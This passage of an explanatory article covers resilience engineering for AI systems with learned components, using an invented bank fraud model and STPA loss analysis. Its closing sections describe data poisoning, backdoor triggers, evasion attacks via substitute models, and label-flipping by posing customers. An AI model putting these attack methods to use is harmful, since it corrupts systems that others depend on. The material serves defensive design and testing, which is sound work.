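# Resilience of AI systems with learning-based components

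## What resilience means for a system that learns

Resilience, for an engineered system, is the ability to provide required capability under disturbance, to recover that capability after losing it, and to adapt so that the next disturbance does less harm. *System Resilience*, an article by Brtis, Cureton and colleagues in the field's online body of knowledge (SEBoK), dates the term's arrival in systems engineering to about 2006 and its popularity to 2010. The idea applies to power grids and hospitals as much as to software. It is harder to apply when part of the system is a machine-learning model, because the model learns its behaviour from data and nobody writes that behaviour down. If conditions change from those the data reflects, the model can fail without any component breaking or any alarm going off.

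A disturbance is any event or trend, accidental or hostile, that can lower a system's performance. Engineers also call this an adversity, disruption or catalyst. Degradation is a fall in performance below its normal level, even if no alarm shows it. A loss is an outcome that the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable, such as an injury, a failed mission or stolen money. Much of resilience work consists of preventing degradation from leading to a loss.

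### A component whose behaviour comes from data

A component of a system is learning-based if its behaviour comes from training on data, whether or not it keeps learning in use. Examples include a spam filter trained once and then frozen, and a recommendation engine that updates every hour.

During training, an algorithm adjusts a model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the model's outputs fit a set of examples. *Agile, Antifragile, Artificial-Intelligence-Enabled, Command and Control* (2021), a paper on military command systems, describes the result geometrically. The examples lie in a space of many dimensions, and training approximates the shape of the regions in it. The model's prediction for a new case depends on where the case falls in that space. By default, the model makes a prediction even when the case is far from every training example, where the prediction may be worthless.

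In *Resilience and Resilient Systems of Artificial Intelligence*, a review of threats and countermeasures, Moskalenko, Kharchenko and colleagues (2023) count the opacity of deep neural networks as a vulnerability in its own right, because an attack on a network shows up only in its wrong behaviour, never in an inspection of its code and parameters.

Developers usually decide whether to deploy a trained model by testing it on data they held back from training. *Towards Resilient Artificial Intelligence* (Eigner, Eresheim and colleagues, 2021) points out that an accuracy figure does not show how a model will perform on a wider range of inputs, under attack, or over time.

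Time matters because of drift, a change in the inputs *x* or in the relation between the inputs and the correct answers *y*. If only the distribution of inputs P(*x*) changes, the drift is called covariate shift. For example, a bank's customers buy more gifts in December, but the signs of fraud stay the same. If P(*y*|*x*) changes, the drift is called real concept drift. For example, a pattern of purchases that used to indicate an honest customer now often indicates a thief, so what the model learned about that pattern is no longer true.

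Retraining on newer data is the standard remedy, but it can cause two problems. A neural network can lose old skills while it acquires new ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting, and Moskalenko and colleagues note that it is hard for a large system to adapt quickly without forgetting. Retraining also gives an attacker an opportunity to poison the model, which means corrupting its training data so that it learns wrong behaviour. The attacker can make the false data look like drift, and according to the same review, existing drift detectors cannot tell a genuine change from a staged one.

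The last stage is replacement, when the owner swaps in a new model or a supplier ships a new version. Every retraining is also a small replacement. The interface may stay the same while the model's behaviour changes in ways that no changelog records, and test results for the old model are no longer evidence about the new one.

### One disturbance, four properties

An invented example helps to distinguish the related terms. A bank handles 1,000,000 payments a day, 2,000 of them fraudulent. It uses a model, retrained every week, that catches 90% of the fraud. It has also kept a set of written rules that catches 65%. The bank has set a performance floor of 60%, the lowest catch rate at which it still counts the service as delivered. Confirmed labels, which establish whether a payment was fraudulent, arrive after 30 days. The fraudsters then change their method, and the model's catch rate falls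 to 50%.

**Reliability** is the ability to run without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. Its classic measures are the failure rate and the mean time between failures (operating time divided by the number of failures). *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems* (Mishra, Rao and colleagues, 2024) proposes applying both to AI. On the day the fraudsters switch tactics, every server in the bank still answers on time, so an engineer who counts outages records no failure. An engineer who counts any fall below the floor records one failure, but after perhaps years of good service, the mean time between failures still looks excellent. Neither figure measures how far performance fell or for how long.

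**Fault tolerance** is narrower than its name suggests. Moskalenko and colleagues describe the usual chain, in which a fault, such as a flipped bit in memory, may cause an error in the system's state, and the error may cause a failure to perform. A fault-tolerant system breaks this chain, often by duplicating parts. A second copy of the model on another machine would protect the bank if a server failed. It doesn't help here, because nothing is faulty in the ordinary sense and the copy misses the same payments.

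*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) defines resilience as continuing to operate when a fault or error has occurred, which is close to what Brtis and colleagues call fault tolerance. According to the white paper, this is harder with learned parts because engineers struggle to define abnormal behaviour when the inputs are as varied as camera images, and to build redundant versions that differ enough from one another. Two models of different design that learned from the same payments may well miss the same problems.

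**Robustness** is the ability to maintain performance under a disturbance without changing. A robust model would have kept catching nearly 90% after the switch, perhaps because it relied on signs that thieves cannot easily alter. The bank's model was not robust to this disturbance, though it may be robust to others, such as missing fields or a burst of holiday shopping.

**Resilience** also includes what happens after performance falls. Suppose the bank notices the fall and hands decisions to its written rules. If the new method does not also defeat the rules, the catch rises back above the floor. The bank then collects labels, retrains the model, returns it to service, and makes a change so that the next switch does less damage. *Adversarial Resilience Learning* (2018) illustrates that last step with a hypothetical system that suffers two damaging events. The first pushes performance below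 the failure threshold. The system then recovers and improves, and it stays above the threshold after the second. The stages in this example are plan, absorb, recover and adapt, a sequence that Moskalenko and colleagues trace to a 2012 report on natural disasters from the US National Academy of Sciences.

Readers of the research literature have to check which of these properties a paper measured. Moskalenko and colleagues found that some authors used "resilience" to mean robustness to adversarial attacks, while others used it to mean robustness to hardware faults. Work on adaptation to drift sometimes compared only how fast performance recovered and ignored how far it fell. Kott, Blakely and colleagues (2018) describe similar confusion in security in *Approaches to Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, the record of a NATO workshop. They complain that people often conflate resilience with risk or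 robustness, but acknowledge that nobody has worked out exactly how the three are related.

### Whether avoiding trouble counts

The International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE) has a working group on resilient systems, whose definition is a short one: "the ability to provide required capability when facing adversity". Sarah Standard, a US defence official responsible for cybersecurity testing, used nearly the same words in a talk that appears in SERC's *Test and Evaluation for Cyberattack Resilience* (2023). (SERC is the Systems Engineering Research Center, a university research centre that the US defence department funds.)

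The word "required" means that somebody has to decide how much capability is enough before anyone can call a system resilient. For the bank, that amount is the 60% floor, so a period of running on the written rules counts as success. If the word were "normal" instead, the same period would count as failure.

Engineers disagree about whether resilience includes avoiding adversity. Brtis and colleagues describe a reactive perspective, which limits resilience to what a system does after it meets adversity, and a proactive one, which also includes steps to avoid it. The INCOSE group wants to include both and lists three objectives: avoiding, withstanding and recovering from adversity. ISO/IEC's draft international standard, *Systems and software engineering — Systems resilience concepts* (2024), lists the same three. Under this broader definition, a stealth aircraft that radar never detects is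 resilient.

Kott and colleagues define resilience as the recovery of performance after an unexpected impact has degraded it, so a system that never degrades has not shown resilience. *RFI Response* (Beling, 2024), a submission to a US government consultation on cyber-physical systems, separates prevention from resilience at the "loss scenario", the point at which an attacker has final control. Prevention tries to keep the attacker from reaching that point, and resilience starts there and tries to keep the scenario from ending in a loss. *Trustworthy Edge AI* (Sen and Dasgupta, 2026) makes much the same distinction for AI on small distributed devices, where security aims to prevent compromise and resilience keeps the service going when prevention is incomplete.

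The broad reading is sensible, since customers don't care whether their bank avoided an attack or recovered from one, and avoiding it may be cheaper. But it allows any security budget to count as resilience, and an organisation can claim to be resilient without ever having practised a recovery. The two camps also differ less than their definitions suggest. Beling's own framework includes monitoring for early signs of failure and acting before it happens, which a strictly reactive view would have to exclude.

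How much avoidance helps a learned component depends on the disturbance. It does little against drift, since a bank, for example, cannot stop its customers and thieves from changing their habits. It is much more useful against poisoning, because nobody has to undo the effect of a corrupted example that never reached the training data. It seems sensible to count avoidance as a means to resilience but to ask for separate evidence of recovery, however good the defences are.

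### Three traditions

Loss-driven engineering grew out of safety engineering and treats safety, security and resilience as one problem. Designers start from the losses that stakeholders cannot accept, then work out how the system's actions, or its failure to act, could cause them. The design must prevent or limit those losses. The best-known method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), works back from losses to unsafe control actions and their causes. Beling calls the approach threat-agnostic because the loss is the same whether a thief, a storm or a software bug causes it, so the designer does not have to guess which one will.

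Cyber resiliency began in defence computing, out of disappointment with prevention. Musman and Agbolosu-Amison (2014), of the US research organisation MITRE, describe a shift from trying to stop attacks towards building systems that withstand incidents, and add that the lack of a clear definition had slowed progress. Bodeau and Graubart's Cyber Resiliency Engineering Framework (2011) was an early landmark. Kott and colleagues say the working assumption is that a system has been or will be compromised, and cite John Chambers, then head of the network company Cisco, as saying that every company has either been hacked or not yet noticed. In this tradition, keeping the mission going with an intruder already inside matters more than protecting the computers it depends on. Later guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology widened the field to include accidents and natural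 events.

Resilience engineering studies people and organisations. Erik Hollnagel founded the field with David Woods and others. His introduction, *Resilience Engineering*, refers back to a 2006 book that described resilience as an organisation's ability to maintain or regain a "dynamically stable state". Hollnagel has since moved the emphasis from resilience as a property to resilient performance, which is something people do. This view rests on the observation that people try to do what seems right to them at the time, whether it turns out well or badly. Researchers in this tradition want to protect the continuity of difficult work, and they study how people adjust when events exceed what anyone planned for. The name can be confusing because systems engineers, including Brtis and colleagues, also use "resilience engineering" for the technical design of resilient systems.

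### Can a system learn its way to resilience?

None of these traditions began with components that learn their behaviour from data. If adaptation is part of resilience, and a learning system adapts, it might need less help than other machines to be resilient.

Moskalenko and colleagues write that traditional systems need additional built-in means to counteract disturbances, but hypothesize that AI systems might be "naturally" resilient, given the right architecture and training. Their review collects techniques for absorbing disturbances, degrading gracefully and recovering. To absorb disturbances, a system can train on deliberately perturbed examples or combine the votes of diverse models. To degrade gracefully, it can give a coarser answer when it is unsure of a fine one, or switch to a simpler model that adapts faster after a sudden drift. To recover, it can use continual learning or meta-learning,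 which trains a model to pick up new tasks quickly.

The reviewers report in their abstract that the potential is confirmed, but they answer their own research question more cautiously, calling full resilience "potentially possible". Every method has drawbacks, and the methods do not always combine. Training a model against perturbed inputs can undo the tolerance to hardware faults it gained from another kind of training. A technique for adapting a model to a new data source without labels can make the model easier to fool. The reviewers found almost no studies of two kinds of disturbance at once, and none of the work they reviewed had built a fully resilient system. They also left conventional cyber defences and software fault tolerance out of their detailed review, so they never make the comparison with traditional systems that their hypothesis implies.

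On one view, a system can keep learning and still not be resilient, because its learning depends on things outside the model: sensors, data pipelines, people who supply labels, computers for retraining, and a procedure for deciding whether a new version is fit for use. SERC's *Research Highlight* (2026), on a project by Emma Meno and Tyler Cody of Virginia Tech, tends toward this view. It places the problem in the interval between a drop in an AI system's performance and the re-engineering of a solution, and holds that resilience may have to include the systems, technologies and processes that interact with the AI. The project's list of things to test includes detecting degradation, attributing its cause, the operator's readiness and confidence, and retesting after the response. A better training algorithm could help detect degradation and attribute its cause, but it will not make an operator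 ready.

The evidence on this side is also thin. In a simulated minefield, a strategy that used the project's framework encountered fewer mines than a degraded model. That is a reason to prefer some response to degradation over none, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the system around the model, or how much a better-trained model could have achieved alone.

Both positions can be true, under different conditions. Learning alone can make a system resilient only if correct answers reach the model soon after the world changes and an attacker cannot forge them. Learning from new data must not erase what the model learned before. Until the model has adapted, its performance must stay above the floor, or it must contain its own fallback. Some systems come close to meeting these conditions, such as a program that forecasts electricity demand for the next hour. It gets the true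 figure an hour later, from meters that few people have reason to tamper with.

The sceptical position holds only if a component depends on things that the disturbance can reach, or that work too slowly to help. Dependence alone is not enough, because every component depends on something, if only electricity. Much of the disagreement is therefore about where the AI system ends. If "training" includes the staff who confirm labels and the engineers who approve each release, good training can produce resilience, but the hypothesis then includes everything the sceptics asked for. If the system is only the model, the hypothesis looks false for any task with slow or corruptible feedback.

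The invented bank gets feedback slowly. Its model is retrained every week, but the training data contains no confirmed examples of the new fraud method for the first 30 days after the fraudsters switch. If the bank treats payments as honest until they are labeled fraudulent, the weekly retraining may even teach the model that the new method is normal. During that month, only the written rules, which do not learn, can keep the bank above its floor, and somebody has to notice the trouble in time to switch them on.

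## Deciding which losses the design must prevent

The bank's floor of 60% protects against only one kind of harm, missed fraud. A system that blocked all 1,000,000 payments would catch every fraud and clear the floor, but it would also block every legitimate payment, and the bank would soon lose its customers. Loss-driven engineering starts by listing the outcomes that the bank and its customers cannot accept. The bank needs this list before it can choose a sensible floor or decide when to switch to the written rules.

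### Why one analysis for safety, security and resilience

MITRE employees developed loss-driven systems engineering in 2017 and 2018 while trying to improve a customer's work on resilience, security and safety, according to *The Value of Loss-Driven Systems Engineering (LDSE)* (Brtis and Cureton, 2022). A 2020 special issue of INCOSE's practitioner magazine, *INSIGHT*, set it out at length. In that issue, John Brtis and Michael McEvilley contrast it with ordinary systems engineering, which is driven by capability. People value a system for what it can do, so the standard handbooks explain how to deliver that capability and leave possible losses to specialists, in separate chapters.

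Brtis and McEvilley tried to establish where safety, security and resilience overlap, but gave up because practitioners' definitions varied so much. They concluded that the boundaries don't matter as long as somebody meets all the objectives. Each specialty has its own lists of assets (things of value), ways of losing them, adversities that could cause the loss, and techniques for coping. Safety engineers mostly protect human life and the environment, while resilience engineers protect the system's capability. Some specialties cover only deliberate attacks. Brtis and McEvilley want engineers to pool these lists and look for ways to prevent each loss, limit it, or recover from it.

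Pooling different teams' analyses should save work. At the bank, a security team might study poisoned training data, a reliability team a broken data feed, and fraud analysts a change in thieves' tactics. All three disturbances can lead the model to approve stolen payments, and the same fallback might help with all of them. If the teams work separately, they could each describe the same loss and build their own fallback.

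Separate teams can also produce designs that conflict. Kenneth Cureton, who once worked as chief systems engineer on a space station lifeboat, describes a hypothetical rescue vehicle that stays docked for about 90 days. Safety engineers would typically keep it partly powered, with many sensors reporting hazards to the station. Reliability engineers would typically let it hibernate with few or no sensors running. Landing requirements conflict too, because a sick astronaut needs to land close to a hospital, which takes wings or rockets, but people on the ground are safer if the vehicle comes down in a distant landing zone, where a parachute is enough. Cureton borrows the medical rule "first do no harm", so that preventing one loss does not cause a worse one. His thought experiment illustrates the conflicts but doesn't show that a joint analysis would find them sooner than an ordinary design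 review.

A weekly retraining schedule involves a similar conflict. The bank should train on the newest data as soon as it can to limit the harm from drift, but it should also hold that data back until somebody has checked it for poisoning.

Mark Winstead, also of MITRE, looked for principles that the specialties share. He reduced published principles of safety, security and resilience to eight candidates for discussion. Some suit learned components well, such as having more than one way to perform any critical task, but his advice to use proven solutions suits them badly. In safety engineering, a proven design is one that has run for a long time without failing, and a model that the bank replaces every week never runs that long. Winstead does not expect the specialties to disappear, because finding malicious causes still takes a security specialist and finding failing parts still takes a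 reliability expert.

Loss analysis has to come early. Brtis and McEvilley found that most of the changes it requires in standard engineering processes fall near the start of a project, when they want stakeholders to say how much loss they could accept and which degraded modes would still be useful. Requirements about loss can rule out whole architectures, and a bank that learns only after launch that it needs a fallback may already have scrapped the written rules it could have used. Staffing can make early analysis harder. David Endler, a consultant drawing on his own projects, writes that companies often share one safety or reliability engineer among several projects, which leaves these engineers less a part of each team than the designers are.

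The approach is still more of an initiative than an established discipline. In 2022, Brtis and Cureton listed a definition and a taxonomy among the next steps and described its benefits as potential. According to Brtis in *The Latest INCOSE thinking on Resilience and Loss-Driven Systems Engineering*, INCOSE approved a project on it in March 2025 as part of a programme on the future of systems engineering. In February 2026, INCOSE's *INSIGHT* (2026) made it one of six themes, with a single article by Endler that has the same title as his 2020 article.

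Its methods have also spread to neighbouring fields. INCOSE's (2025) slides on cyber-resilient engineering list loss scenarios and a security version of STPA among the field's methods. IEEE Systems Council's *Using System Models and AI to Improve Cyber Resilience* describes linking loss scenarios to protective designs, often "sentinels" that monitor a system for trouble.

### Working back from a loss with STPA

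STPA is based on the safety researcher Nancy Leveson's view that safety is a problem of control. An accident happens when nothing keeps the system within safe limits, which is possible even if every part works as designed. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) summarises the method's handbook in four steps. An automatic emergency brake, which stops a car when the driver reacts too late, can illustrate these steps.

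Analysts first list the stakeholders and what they value, then derive the losses from that list. One loss for the brake is that somebody gets hurt. Analysts then look for hazards, which are states of the system that lead to a loss if the surroundings are bad enough. A car that is following too closely for its speed is in a hazardous state. Separating hazards from losses is useful because designers can influence the gap to the car in front, but not whether its driver stops suddenly. Analysts then restate the hazard as a constraint that the car must keep a safe distance for its speed.

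The next step is to draw a diagram of the control structure, which is everything that enforces the constraints. Each controller sends control actions to a process and receives feedback from it. The braking computer and the driver are both controllers. Hong and colleagues point out that training, human supervision and government regulation also belong in the diagram.

In the third step the analysts take each control action and look for ways in which it could be unsafe. There are four:

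- The controller does not provide the action, as when the brake stays off although a pedestrian is in the road.
- The controller provides it when it is dangerous, as when the car brakes hard on an empty motorway with a lorry behind.
- The action comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- The action stops too soon or goes on too long.

The last step is to write loss scenarios, which explain why a controller might do any of these things. Often the reason lies in its process model, which is its picture of the process it controls. If mud covers a sensor, the computer may conclude that the road is clear and not brake. Analysts respond to the scenario by adding a constraint, such as requiring a warning to the driver when the sensor is dirty, or a new controller. They then update the diagram and repeat the steps, since the addition can cause new problems.

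An older method, Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA), works in the other direction, starting with the ways each component can fail. Its users score every failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiply the scores to rank the risks. STPA doesn't use likelihoods, which suits learned components because their chance of error is hard to estimate after the world changes. But STPA doesn't rank scenarios, so its users have to decide for themselves which ones to spend money on.

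### What a learned controller changes

The process model in a hand-programmed braking computer may consist of a few variables, such as distance and closing speed, and an analyst can work out how each could be wrong. Nobody can do that with a learned controller, because its process model is spread over its parameters. To write the loss scenarios, the analyst has to study the training data and the people who prepared it.

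Those people form their own control loop. Engineers act on the model by choosing its data, training settings and release dates, and they get feedback from test results and reports of failures in use. An unsafe action in this loop can cause an accident months later, but a diagram of the running car does not show this loop.

Most STPA studies of systems with machine learning have left out the development process. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) searched for such studies and found 144 papers, of which 31 remained after duplicates and papers that only mentioned the subject were removed. Autonomous road vehicles were the most common object of study. Only two of the 31 papers modelled the development process, while the rest looked only at operation. None of them analysed the internal workings of the machine learning model.

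Qi and colleagues propose an extension, DeepSTPA, which adds both missing parts. It includes control loops for preparing data, training, evaluation and deployment, and it divides the model into its layers. They tried it on an emergency brake whose controller learns by trial and error in simulation, where a reward function scores its behaviour. Ordinary STPA shows that the component may fail to send the right braking signal. By including the development loop, they could trace this failure to a developer leaving a secondary goal out of the reward function or choosing the wrong training settings. They also found that an image-processing layer within the model might be set too coarsely and lose detail.

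The test of DeepSTPA was weak. Its inventors compared it with another team's published STPA analysis of an emergency brake and rated both methods themselves. They judged that DeepSTPA identified hazards "comprehensively" and STPA "partially", but that DeepSTPA was more complex and took more time. They did not count the hazards or give the task to independent analysts, and they concede that a bigger diagram yields more findings. Some of the resulting requirements, such as balancing trying new actions with using known ones, are also too vague to test.

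The development loop still looks like a sound addition because it brings in decisions that particular people make and could make differently. The layers are less convincing because a coarse setting in one layer is a property of the design and hardly a control action, and the findings may be useless once the developers choose a different kind of network.

Retraining creates a further difficulty because it replaces a controller in the diagram after the analysis is done. The losses, hazards and constraints stay valid, since they describe what people cannot accept, whichever model is running. The loss scenarios may go out of date, because they describe how one particular model comes to make errors. Winstead makes the general point that engineers' understanding of a system in operation gets worse unless they maintain it, because the system's surroundings change and attackers gain skill. But few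 teams that update a model weekly could repeat the full analysis each time.

Hong and colleagues get around this by treating the replacement of a model as a control action by the data scientists and putting it through the same checklist as any other. An upgrade can come too early, perhaps because the data scientists trust the new version's improvements and don't check how it works with the rest of the system. It can also come too late, because they have more data than they can handle. The analysis then covers the conditions under which any new version may enter service. It cannot predict what a given version has learned, so somebody still has to test each one.

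### STPA on machine-learning products

People have little experience with STPA outside cars, ships and robots. For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed 30 people who managed the social and ethical risks of machine learning at six companies. The interviewers spent about five minutes introducing each method, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA, and then discussed each for ten minutes. Many interviewees liked the structure and the idea of starting from stakeholders and losses.

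The interviewees also expected difficulties. One researcher said it was hard to get people in machine learning to "write down a model of the entire system". Others could not see where to draw the system's boundary, especially for a general-purpose model with no defined use. Product teams are rewarded for launching products, and several interviewees doubted that such teams would make time for the analysis and wanted concrete evidence that STPA worked before trying it. None of the interviewees had a background in safety engineering or had carried out an analysis, so their first impressions are better evidence about whether companies would adopt the method than about whether it works.

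Hong and colleagues did carry one out, supervising the language model GPT-4o as it generated stakeholders, losses and hazards. They chose a harmless-looking product, a chat assistant that recommends hiking trails. This produced 20 stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, and the researchers merged the hazards into 50. Generating the hazards took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars. One hazard they say they would otherwise have missed was that the assistant might send hikers into ecologically sensitive areas.

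The researchers designed controllers for three of the 50 hazards. Going through the checklist, they found that their first design included a dashboard for monitoring the assistant but nothing to ensure that an operator would look at it, or keep looking after a run of false alarms. They added automatic alerts, a process for reducing false alarms, and a monthly check-in with the operator. Finding this flaw may be the most useful result of the exercise, because monitoring commonly fails when nobody reads the dashboard, and tests of the model would never reveal that.

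This position paper has one worked example and no comparison with a team working without STPA or without the language model. Some of the 50 hazards are also doubtful, and a language model can produce many such entries very quickly. One is that the system lacks a central dashboard. In Leveson's terms that is a missing solution, since the lack of a dashboard is not itself a state in which hikers are in danger.

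### From losses to supporting systems

The unread dashboard illustrates Cody, Freeman and Beling's more general argument, in *On the role of loss-driven systems analysis in assessing AI ethics* (2024), that an ethical evaluation of machine learning must extend beyond the model. They propose using STPA to find the external systems, technologies and processes that a responsible deployment needs, and then using resilience engineering principles to turn the findings into testable requirements. They seem to use the term "resilience engineering" as systems engineers do.

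A constraint such as "the system must not harm customers" applies to the whole system. No model can satisfy it alone, because any model will sometimes be wrong. The analyst therefore identifies what else is needed to detect errors, limit their effects and correct them, such as a monitor, a fallback or a person with the authority to intervene. To turn these safeguards into resilience requirements, the analyst sets limits that a tester can measure, such as how far performance may fall, how soon somebody must notice, and how long recovery may take.

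The argument is persuasive about what an evaluation should cover. It also links each supporting system to a loss, so an engineer who wants to remove a monitor to save money can look up which loss it was there to prevent. But the argument doesn't guarantee that STPA will find all the supporting systems a model needs, or more of them than an experienced engineer with a good checklist would. Testing either claim, or the quality of the resulting requirements, would take a trial. SERC's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Resilience Through Evaluation of Systems and Technology* (2025) is intended for planning tests of AI-enabled systems.

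### Two losses and three requirements

The bank in the fraud example must prevent two losses: thieves take money, and honest customers cannot pay. The hazard behind the first is a system that catches less than 60% of fraud, which lets through more than 800 frauds a day. The hazard behind the second is a system that blocks more honest payments than the bank can promptly sort out. Even small error rates matter, because there are 499 honest payments for every fraudulent one. If the system wrongly blocks one honest payment in a thousand, 998 honest payments fail each day.

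Two controllers matter most. The model approves or blocks payments. The fraud team controls the model: it retrains the model, releases new versions, and can hand decisions to the written rules. Customers' complaints give the team quick but patchy feedback, long before the confirmed labels arrive. Going through the control actions gives unsafe ones such as these:

| Control action | How it becomes unsafe | Loss | A possible scenario |
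|---|---|---|---|
| Model blocks a payment | It lets a fraudulent payment through | Money stolen | The thieves' new method looks like honest spending in the training data |
| Model blocks a payment | It blocks an honest payment | Customers blocked | December gift-buying differs from the payments in the training data |
| Team switches to the written rules | It switches too late | Money stolen | The team waits for confirmed labels |
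| Team switches to the written rules | It stays on them too long | Either | Nobody has the job of deciding when the model may return |
| Team releases a retrained model | It releases the model too early | Either | The training data counts recent, unreported fraud as honest |

From these the bank can write three requirements, with some limits still to be filled in:

1. When there are signs that the model is catching less than 60% of fraud, the fraud team must switch to the written rules within a set time, without waiting for confirmed labels.
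2. Whether the model or the rules are deciding, the system must block no more than a set share of honest payments, and the bank must release a wrongly blocked payment within a set time.
3. The retraining pipeline must not use a payment as an example of honest spending until 30 days have passed without a fraud label, and no retrained model may enter service until it has done at least as well as the current one on confirmed cases.

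The first requirement is worth having because the bank would miss more frauds if it waited for labels. When the model catches 50% of frauds, the bank misses 1,000 a day. The rules would miss 700 a day, unless the new method defeats them too. Over the 30 days before labels arrive, the difference is 9,000 frauds.

The second requirement limits what the bank may do to meet the first. A fraud team can always catch more thieves by blocking more payments, and the written rules may block more honest customers' payments than the model does. If the bank analysed theft alone, it might adopt a fallback that stopped thieves but drove away customers, the kind of remedy Cureton warns against.

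The third requirement deals with the retraining loop. If the pipeline counts every unlabelled payment as honest, 30 days after the thieves' switch the training data contains 30,000 missed frauds marked as honest, compared with 6,000 in a normal month. Analysing only the running system would not have led to this requirement. The drawback is that the model will learn a month late about harmless changes in how customers spend, and may block some honest payments in the meantime.

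Each requirement depends on something outside the model, as Cody and colleagues would predict. Without labels, the bank needs another source of warning signs. It also needs staff who can release blocked payments and a record of when each label arrived.

### Labour, judgement and losses nobody names

The bank example is deliberately small. A real bank has dozens of controllers, and the trail assistant shows how fast the numbers grow. Language models can produce the lists quickly, but judging them still takes a lot of work. Hong and colleagues had 10 to 15 possible designs for each of their 50 hazards, which is at least 500 proposals to weigh, and they pursued three hazards. They warn that without technical support the exercise can feel like bureaucratic paperwork. A team with little time would probably do better to analyse a few severe losses properly than to catalogue every inconvenience.

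Analysts use judgement at every step, including when they decide where the system ends, how finely to divide the hazards, and which scenarios are plausible. When researchers merge 1,159 hazards into 50, a rare but serious one can easily be lost in a general category. Qi and colleagues note that STPA's four kinds of unsafe control action are complete, but this holds only for the control actions in the diagram. If the analysts forget that the bank's data supplier can change a field without notice, they will not check that action. An independent second analysis would help to show how much the results depend on the analysts, though it would double the labour.

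The hardest cases are losses that nobody names. Suppose the bank's model blocks few honest payments overall, but blocks those that immigrants send home far more often than other customers' payments. The model could still meet the second requirement every day. The loss would enter the analysis only if someone taking part knew of it and had the standing to raise it. Rismani and colleagues heard repeatedly that the risks a team considers depend on who takes part, and that finding the right outsiders takes time that product teams don't want to spend. Hong and colleagues' long list of indirect stakeholders is a partial remedy.

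STPA cannot resolve some disagreements. Rismani and colleagues give the example of software that classifies people by gender, which STPA might make slightly safer without settling whether anyone should build it. They also credit safety engineering with large reductions in accidents in fields such as aerospace and medical devices, but note that new regulation and changes within organisations accompanied successful adoption elsewhere. It is hard to know how much a company would gain from STPA without those changes.

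Even when the list includes the right losses, the final step of writing scenarios depends on what the analysts know about how systems fail. An analyst who has never heard of data poisoning is unlikely to write a scenario in which thieves pose as customers and report honest payments as fraud, so that the model learns to block such payments when it is next retrained.

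## Listing what can disturb a learning system

A list of known disturbances helps analysts write loss scenarios they would not have thought of themselves. Researchers sort these disturbances in different ways. Moskalenko and colleagues sort them by mechanism into drift, adversarial attacks (deliberate manipulation of the data or the model) and faults. The Virginia Tech team behind FAIREST, a framework for planning resilience tests, calls disturbances "catalysts". According to SERC, the team's initial taxonomy separates adversarial from non-adversarial catalysts.

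These two schemes divide disturbances differently, one by mechanism and the other by intent. If an attacker flips a bit in a chip's memory with a laser, Moskalenko and colleagues count it as a fault, while FAIREST would presumably count it as an adversarial catalyst. Drift is usually unintentional, but thieves cause it on purpose when they change their methods to escape a fraud model. Knowing the mechanism helps an engineer choose a remedy, but the intent matters too because an attacker may try something else once the remedy is in place. The engineer also needs to know where each disturbance enters the system to decide where to put a check and who should be responsible for it.

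### Inputs in use

Drift reaches a model through its inputs. Besides covariate shift and real concept drift, Moskalenko and colleagues list prior-probability shift, in which the proportions of the correct answers, P(*y*), change. If fraud rises from two payments in a thousand to four, a model that learned the old rate may block too few payments. A new class can also appear, such as a kind of fraud that nobody has labelled before.

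Drift also varies in how fast it happens and whether it recurs. Abrupt drift replaces an old pattern almost at once, gradual drift mixes the old and new patterns for a while, and recurring drift brings back an old pattern, such as Christmas shopping. A "blip" is a rare event so brief that researchers usually don't count it as drift. If a bank retrains its model on a blip, it fits the model to a pattern that has already ended. If it discards what the model learned in December, the model has to learn it again a year later.

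*Modeling Resilience of Collaborative AI Systems* (2024) describes a sudden, accidental disturbance. A robot at a conveyor belt learned from a person's gestures until its performance score held steady at or above 0.40. The researchers then switched off the lights. The score fell to zero, and the robot learned again until it recovered. Few disturbances are easier to handle, since the cause is obvious and the robot has a human teacher.

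The US National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter on testing AI for the Air Force, gives examples of disturbances that are harder to notice. Landscapes in satellite images change over the years, and dirt builds up on sensors. Even an update to a sensor's software can alter the data enough to make an unchanged model perform worse. The sensor still delivers images in the right format, so the system reports no error.

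An evasion attack changes the input but not the model. The attacker looks for a small change *ε* to an input *x*, preferably one that no person would notice, for which the model's output *f*(*x* + *ε*) differs from *f*(*x*). An attacker with full knowledge of the model can calculate such a change, while others can submit many trial inputs or use the model's outputs to train a substitute and attack that. Attacking a substitute can work because an input that causes an error in one model often causes an error in another that does the same task.

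Moskalenko and colleagues consider attacks without inside knowledge the greatest threat in practice. The National Academies' committee partly agrees. It found that attacks needing unimpeded access to a model are unlikely to be practical against well-defended Air Force systems, but warned that attackers may get around this obstacle by using substitute models. Evasion can go unnoticed for a long time because the model still performs normally on everyone else's inputs.

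### Training data and labels

Accidents often damage training data. Software loses values while collecting or storing them, and people mislabel examples. The system's performance falls only when a model trained on the bad data enters service, perhaps weeks after the error.

Attackers can add false training examples, alter existing ones or change their labels, which moves the boundaries that the model learns. They may not need to break into a system to do this. Moskalenko and colleagues note that organisations sometimes outsource data collection to places they do not control, to save money or to comply with local data protection laws.

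In a backdoor attack, the attacker poisons the training data so that the model learns to misbehave when its input contains a particular trigger, such as a mark on an object. Without the trigger the model performs normally, so it passes ordinary tests and can go unnoticed for a long time before it suddenly fails. The National Academies' committee considers it intractable to test for every possible trigger.

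### The learning process

A model can learn the wrong thing from sound data if its developers choose unsuitable training settings or reward the wrong behaviour. Moskalenko and colleagues classify developers' mistakes as design faults. They use the term "logic corruption" when an attacker gets into the training software and alters the learning algorithm, which can do similar damage.

In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from rewards, an attacker can disrupt training without access to the training software. Tampering with the system's surroundings or sensors changes which actions seem to earn rewards. Collecting new data won't fix a flawed learning process, whether the cause is hostile or accidental, because the same process will train the next model.

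### Stored parameters and hardware

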